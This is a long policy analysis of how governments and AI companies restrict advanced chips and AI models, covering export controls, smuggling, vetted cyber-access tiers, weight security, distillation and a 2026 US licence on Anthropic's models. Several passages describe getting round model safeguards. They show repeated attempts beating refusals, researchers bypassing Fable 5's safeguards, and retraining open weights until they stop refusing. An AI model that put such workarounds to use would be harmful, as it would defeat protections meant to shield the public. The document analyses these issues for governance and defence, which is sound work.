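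| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Nine states |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No | Restriction collapsed |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | Partly | On paper | Large secret violation |

The table's five cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most. Nuclear weapons meet nearly all the conditions and encryption meets none, so those two cases would fit almost any ranking. Tokugawa Japan suggests that agreement can make up for high civilian demand, at least within one country at peace. The biological case suggests that agreement helps less when nobody can check compliance.

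The conditions also change over time, sometimes because of the restriction itself. The encryption rules encouraged foreign companies to develop their own products, so the number of suppliers grew. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, reduced demand for enrichment plants, because a country that could buy reactor fuel had less reason to build its own plant.

AI and synthetic biology meet some of the same conditions but not others. The table has two rows for AI models because those kept on their developers' servers are much easier to restrict than open-weight ones.

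| Technology | Scarce input | Visible | Few suppliers | Little civilian demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| AI models on developers' servers | Partly | Partly | Yes, at the frontier | No | No |
| Open-weight AI models | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| DNA synthesis | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Open-weight models most closely resemble encryption software, since anyone with a copy can make more. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest models need expensive hardware, so a shortage of chips still limits what people can do with the weights. This limit weakens as smaller models become more capable.

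DNA synthesis can be only partly controlled. A company that makes DNA to order can check its customers' orders and refuse to make dangerous sequences, but it can't see what a laboratory makes on its own machine. Thousands of researchers need synthetic DNA every day, so a general restriction would seriously disrupt their work, but few of them need the sequences of the most dangerous pathogens.

None of these technologies has the separation between peaceful and harmful uses that made the nuclear bargain possible. Reactor fuel is physically different from bomb material, but a chip that trains a medical model can also train one used for hacking, and often the same model can do both. Advanced chips are still the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, and the American government has concentrated its AI export controls on them.

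## Restricting chips and computing power

AI developers need data, methods and computing power, and of these, governments can most easily withhold computing power. People can copy data and methods as easily as they copied encryption software. Chips are physical objects made by few companies, only one customer can use a chip at a time, and officials can count chips and measure their performance. The most advanced chips also depend on specialised memory that is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

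The size of the equipment hinders smuggling less than one might expect. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, dismissed reports that its best chips were reaching China, pointing out that one of its systems weighed "nearly two tonnes". But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

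### Who can cut off access

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced kind | The Dutch government, and the United States through American parts |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD in the United States | The American government |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan, and the United States through American equipment |
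| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | South Korea and the United States |
| Data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | The host government, and the United States through chip licences |
| Rented computing power | The same companies and their resellers | The provider, by closing an account |

The United States appears in most rows because its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Washington still needs its allies' help. When it tightened the controls in December 2024, it exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching ones, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

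Controls on chipmaking machines involve few suppliers but work slowly, because a factory that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones. Cloud providers can cut off a customer within minutes, but there are many of them to supervise.

### How a chip control works

American chip controls start from a performance threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

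Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting the speed for a different format.

An exporter whose chip is over the threshold needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means that it normally refuses. For others it decides case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Among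 other things, the exporter must certify that:

- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed 50% of its shipments to American users
- sales to China will not delay American orders
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment
- the buyer will check its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users

After the sale, officials can visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to sell to it. This work needs staff, but the think tank CNAS (2025) found that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even though its duties had grown a great deal since 2022.

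### American policy since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on about 2,000 H800s. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the rule's drafters also underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

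In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, and it restricted many more of them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's calculating power but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal in calculating power to about 224,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparing AI chips. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, so a limit on calculating speed restricted training models much more than using them.

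In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country group. It also covered the weights of some AI models. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

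Policy on sales to China has changed repeatedly since then. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, and the January 2026 rule put this into effect. The policy tightened again in May 2026, when BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, and in November, when it restricted the renting of chips abroad.

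Congress may soon add further restrictions. By 9 December 2026, negotiators had put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which still needed a final vote in both chambers. The three bills cover sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, exports of chipmaking equipment, and smuggling, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The package would also press allies to stop servicing machines already in Chinese chip factories.

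### How many chips people smuggle

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges because the trade is hidden. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by the research group Epoch AI, added up the cases in indictments and investigative reporting and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it put the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The bottom of the range is fairly secure because it roughly matches the documented cases, while the top depends on how much smuggling investigators miss.

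Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips.

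In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If the charges are right, much of the smuggling goes through companies that place big orders. Such smuggling is easier to trace than the theft of a few chips, provided somebody checks where the chips end up.

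### Checking where a chip is

One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to have a way of checking whether their chips have gone to a forbidden country. In the most demanding version, a trusted computer sends a message, or "ping", to the chip, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

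maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a computer in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer but can't make it seem nearer, unless he extracts the chip's secret code and has another computer answer. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

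The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, though he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

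The Chip Security Act may be weaker than a system of location pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. If the inspections are predictable, a company can move chips before the inspectors arrive. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill does not require a kill switch, a point its supporters stress on the campaign page *The Chip Security Act*. A location check could therefore reveal a smuggled chip but not turn it off.

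### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies don't have to smuggle chips if they can rent them in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. For nearly twenty years, American regulators did not count cloud computing as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let them regulate it, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

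The rule of November 2026 instead controls the chips in the data centre. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that work together as one count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing power between linked sites. Those already serving such customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

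*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though American companies that report their shipments are exempt. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, which suggests that Chinese firms relied heavily on rented chips.

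All this depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would make smaller providers use a tool to verify their users' identity and location, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). A front company with credible documents could still pass the identity check. A provider is more likely to notice a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, than somebody renting a few chips for an afternoon.

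### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, and policy changes make it hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Beijing allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy H200s while still trying to promote domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. This suggests that Chinese chips were not good or plentiful enough.

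A rough calculation shows how long a delay to expect. Suppose the computing power behind the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, and the controls leave a developer with 1/k of what it would otherwise have. It then reaches each size of training run late by:

delay in years = log k / log g

If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a developer with half the computing power is six months behind, and one with a quarter is a year behind. Epoch AI's median estimate attributes a third of China's computing power to smuggling. By the same calculation, losing that third would set Chinese developers back only about three and a half months. The calculation assumes that the largest training run grows in proportion to a country's total stock of chips. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so the real delay may be shorter.

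Chinese models have stayed only months behind the best American ones, which is consistent with these figures. The controls have probably contributed to the gap, but differences in money, staff and experience could also explain some of it.

### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions may force customers who can't buy from Nvidia to buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, which subsidies never could. The income from these sales pays for better chips. Huang makes a similar argument for selling older chips to China, which he thinks would keep the country dependent on American technology.

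Chinese chipmakers have already made progress. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by China's SMIC, more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production combined. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought just over 460,000 from foreign companies. If the two counts cover the same period, Chinese companies supplied roughly 700,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

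The objection is stronger against the ban on selling chips than against the limits on chipmaking equipment. More customers help Huawei only if it can make more chips, and its suppliers need lithography machines and memory to do that. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and would probably have favoured Chinese suppliers even without American controls. Selling Nvidia's chips freely might therefore give Chinese AI developers more computing power now without making China depend on Nvidia for long.

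### Why small groups are mostly unaffected

Chip controls work best against governments and large companies, which need thousands of chips and struggle to hide them. A small group rarely needs to train a frontier model, because it can run one that someone else has released. A server with eight H200s has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the level at which the November rule applies. That rule also covers only customers with headquarters or parent companies in embargoed countries. A criminal gang in Europe could buy such a server, or rent one under a false name, without coming near any limit.

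The AI Diffusion Rule would have left the same gap. It would have let a buyer in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, because BIS considered such amounts too small to pose a significant risk to national security (Faegre Drinker, 2025). This is reasonable if the danger is a rival government training a frontier model, but not if it is a few people using a finished model to hack hospitals. Lowering the limit to a single server would bring universities and small businesses into the licensing system, and a group could still run smaller models on gaming computers.

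Chip controls can still affect small groups indirectly. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a chip shortage in China can delay the release of models that people elsewhere would download. By the calculation above, the delay would be months to perhaps a year, provided that no developer with enough chips released an equally capable model first.

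## Restricting AI models through the companies that make them

Chip controls do not constrain a small group that uses someone else's model, but the model's developer sets the terms of access. The developer can either host the model on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish the weights.

### Hosted models and released weights

Toby Shevlane made an early case for hosting in *Structured Access* (2022), pointing out that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool that does work when a computer runs it. A developer that keeps the file can let people use the tool without giving them the means to rebuild it. OpenAI already offered its GPT-3 models this way, so Shevlane was explaining an existing practice and arguing for more of it.

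Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for limits on who may use a system and for what. These controls last only if users cannot alter or reproduce the system. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. Publishing only part of a system doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable until users found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system.

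A company that hosts its model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company combines these measures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens traffic with separate AI systems called classifiers, and restricts the model further for accounts that look risky. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

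Trained refusals would not stop a patient attacker by themselves. If each disguised request has an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n requests works is:

1 − 0.915^n

The chance of at least one success is 23% after three tries and 59% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers would catch some of them, but the calculation shows why monitoring matters. A host can count failed attempts and shut the account, while nobody counts the attempts on a downloaded model.

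These controls also obstruct honest users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Many defenders were already getting frequent refusals from the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The two models have identical weights, according to the security blog rud.is (2026), which cites Anthropic's August risk report. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers when Fable 5 users ask about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. The restriction therefore depends entirely on how Anthropic serves the model,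 and anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

### Who gets vetted access

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It had begun vetting users for this kind of model two months earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful people. The company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use.

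In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most of the new members could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). These priorities are sensible, but Anthropic applied them privately, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying it for a place.

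Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications for access. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI launched its own scheme, Daybreak, in May and divided it into Blue and Red tiers in August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected flaws |
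| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Special cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |

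Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Firms that test other companies' security need evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Members must normally let Anthropic retain data on their use, and the company can withdraw access if it sees a policy breach. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security field, and it warns that a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

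A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible story might pass the checks for Defense Access, on which Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The higher tiers are harder to enter by deception because applicants need evidence that Anthropic can check with registries and certifying bodies. Those tiers also provide most of the dangerous help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, 95.0%.

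Daybreak Blue removes the outer screening but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so it mainly helps with routine defensive work. Its members gain nothing extra from the most capable models. OpenAI said in September that it would expand access to Astra through Blue after the first tests, but in November Blue members still had the same safeguards on Astra as the public.

More defenders can benefit from a model if they don't have direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a security alert or a suggested repair, so the customer can't ask it to write an attack. Shevlane separates using a model from having its file, and these products restrict use as well. A list of flaws is still useful to an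 attacker, so Anthropic's own scanner is meant for code that the customer owns. That condition is difficult to enforce for open-source software, which anyone can copy.

### What the defenders found

After about a month, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

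Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious. These figures come from the company that sells the model, but the outside checks make it unlikely that most of the findings are false.

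Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code did better, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

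Early access therefore lets defenders find problems sooner, but its value depends on how many they can fix before attackers have a similar model. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop (2026), that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

### Theft of weights

Vetting users does little to restrict access to an AI model if the company can't stop them from copying and sharing it. In 2023 Meta sent approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later the weights were circulating online.

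Hosting avoids that risk but leaves the developer's own security to defeat. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five levels of protection by the attackers that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| 2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees |
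| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in the newsletter Attack Surface AI in June 2026, put the leading companies at roughly level 3. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said most of them were just finishing level 2. Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy recommends level 4 for the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

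Level 3 would be roughly enough against the small groups that worry Suleyman, though not against a hostile government. But RAND set the levels before AI models could break into well-designed networks unaided, and stopping a criminal gang with such a model may now require the next level up. Companies also make ordinary mistakes. On the day Glasswing began, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to Attack Surface AI. A developer can end that kind of breach by cutting off access, but it can't undo a theft of weights, because the thieves have their own copy of the model.

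The size of the file gives defenders some help. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a data centre that limits how fast data can leave also limits how fast a thief can copy one:

time needed = size of the weights / permitted rate

Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours at ten megabytes a second and 23 days at one megabyte a second, so limiting transfer speeds gives staff time to notice. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about whether companies had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer.

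No limit on data flow would protect the methods used to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can share some of this know-how in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could use it to build an equivalent model without stealing anything, although a small group could not.

### Distillation

A developer can imitate a hosted model without breaking into the company's systems. In a process called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but the developer avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. It can then release its model without the original's safeguards.

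In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use, so the pattern shows only when someone compares many accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

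DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with a paper in Nature in September 2025. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, since such text is common online, and it would explain some resemblance between the models, though not the alleged use of thousands of false accounts. However, only the companies that made the accusations hold the account records, and they compete with the companies they accused.

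The classifiers on Fable 5 also screen for attempts to copy the model's capabilities, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Rerouting sensitive questions also limits copying, because anyone who trains another model on Fable 5's answers about hacking gets answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. The protection is only partial, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at hacking to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which Anthropic sells to everyone through Fable 5.

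### The case for open weights

Vetted access lets a few American companies decide who may use a capability that everyone may need for defence. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had given access to about 200. Two of the founding partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors had to wait for a tool the two already had. If the weights were open, any defender could use the model immediately, and any company could offer it for little more than the cost of running it.

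Customers of a hosted model can also lose access suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American government order, and it later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first, according to announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A European hospital or an Asian ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't face that risk. It can also keep its data private, while a member of Anthropic's program normally has to let the company retain some data.

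Open weights also allow independent scrutiny, because anyone can examine the model's internals and repeat a test on the same version years later. A company can change or retire a hosted model, and it chooses what outsiders learn about it. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of the company's protections to avoid helping attackers. Shevlane suggests that developers could let researchers test a hosted model's internals remotely, and that governments or other bodies could take over decisions about access. Both would answer part of the objection, but researchers would still need somebody's permission.

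Suleyman accepts some of this. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that open source had been "the engine of progress in the past", and that it was affordable and let anyone experiment. He aimed his warning about state-like powers at "naive open source", the practice of publishing every new frontier model, however powerful. He conceded that stopping this might be like trying to catch the rain in one's hands. He also admitted to "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because his company, Inflection AI, had raised over a billion dollars and would gain from limits on free competitors.

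Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the same argument without the conflict of interest that comes from having a model to sell. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma*, recorded in June 2026, he predicts that a Chinese developer will soon match Mythos and publish the weights, which would put them within reach of every criminal organisation. The attacks with open models that Britain's NCSC has reported so far were much more ordinary.

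Since Suleyman had no objection to Llama 2, the dispute is largely about where to draw the line. One method is to test a model after modifying it as an abuser might. Before releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of one to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It released the models after concluding that this version stayed below its "High" risk level. This is much better evidence than a test of the model's ordinary behaviour. But OpenAI could not reverse the release, and people may later find better training methods or combine the weights with new tools.

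Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. Suleyman thought in 2023 that this would be hard to reverse, though he wasn't certain. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the idea by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model lost little general ability and still lacked the knowledge after a good deal of later training on such texts, but it could use the information if someone supplied it in a question. The method suits biology, where specific facts matter, better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

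Each of these precautions depends on the developer's willingness to take it. Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their own users, but neither can stop another company from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, which would make the vetting largely ineffective. Mallaby therefore wants the United States and China to agree on rules modelled on the nuclear treaty, with inspections for everyone else. He would loosen the chip controls somewhat to get China's consent.

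## Government licences for using an AI model

A company that hosts its model decides who may use it, but its government can overrule the company. The United States did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model.

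### From a voluntary review to a compulsory licence

On 2 June President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful AI models. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that its section on reviews does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

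That clause limits only what the section itself authorises, so officials could still use other laws, as the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, did ten days later.

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive telephoned the White House about the workaround.

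The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and the findings as minor, and adds that other public models could produce them without a bypass.

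Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination in the world, or to any foreign person "wherever located". This covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

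Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

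The second letter made approval depend more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, while an American student still could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

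- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as partly existing work and partly its own new proposals, so they were not the terms of a licence. Most of the approved organisations abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, because Anthropic was coordinating the model's wider release with the government.

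### How one letter can impose a licence

Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they regulate an industry. Under export law, BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, can act faster by informing a single company in writing that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the requirement applies at once.

BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS does not publish the letters, which often precede a broader public rule. They suit cases where an exporter is about to ship to a suspicious buyer, because a public warning would alert the buyer and a slower one would arrive too late. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners rather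 than to particular customers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

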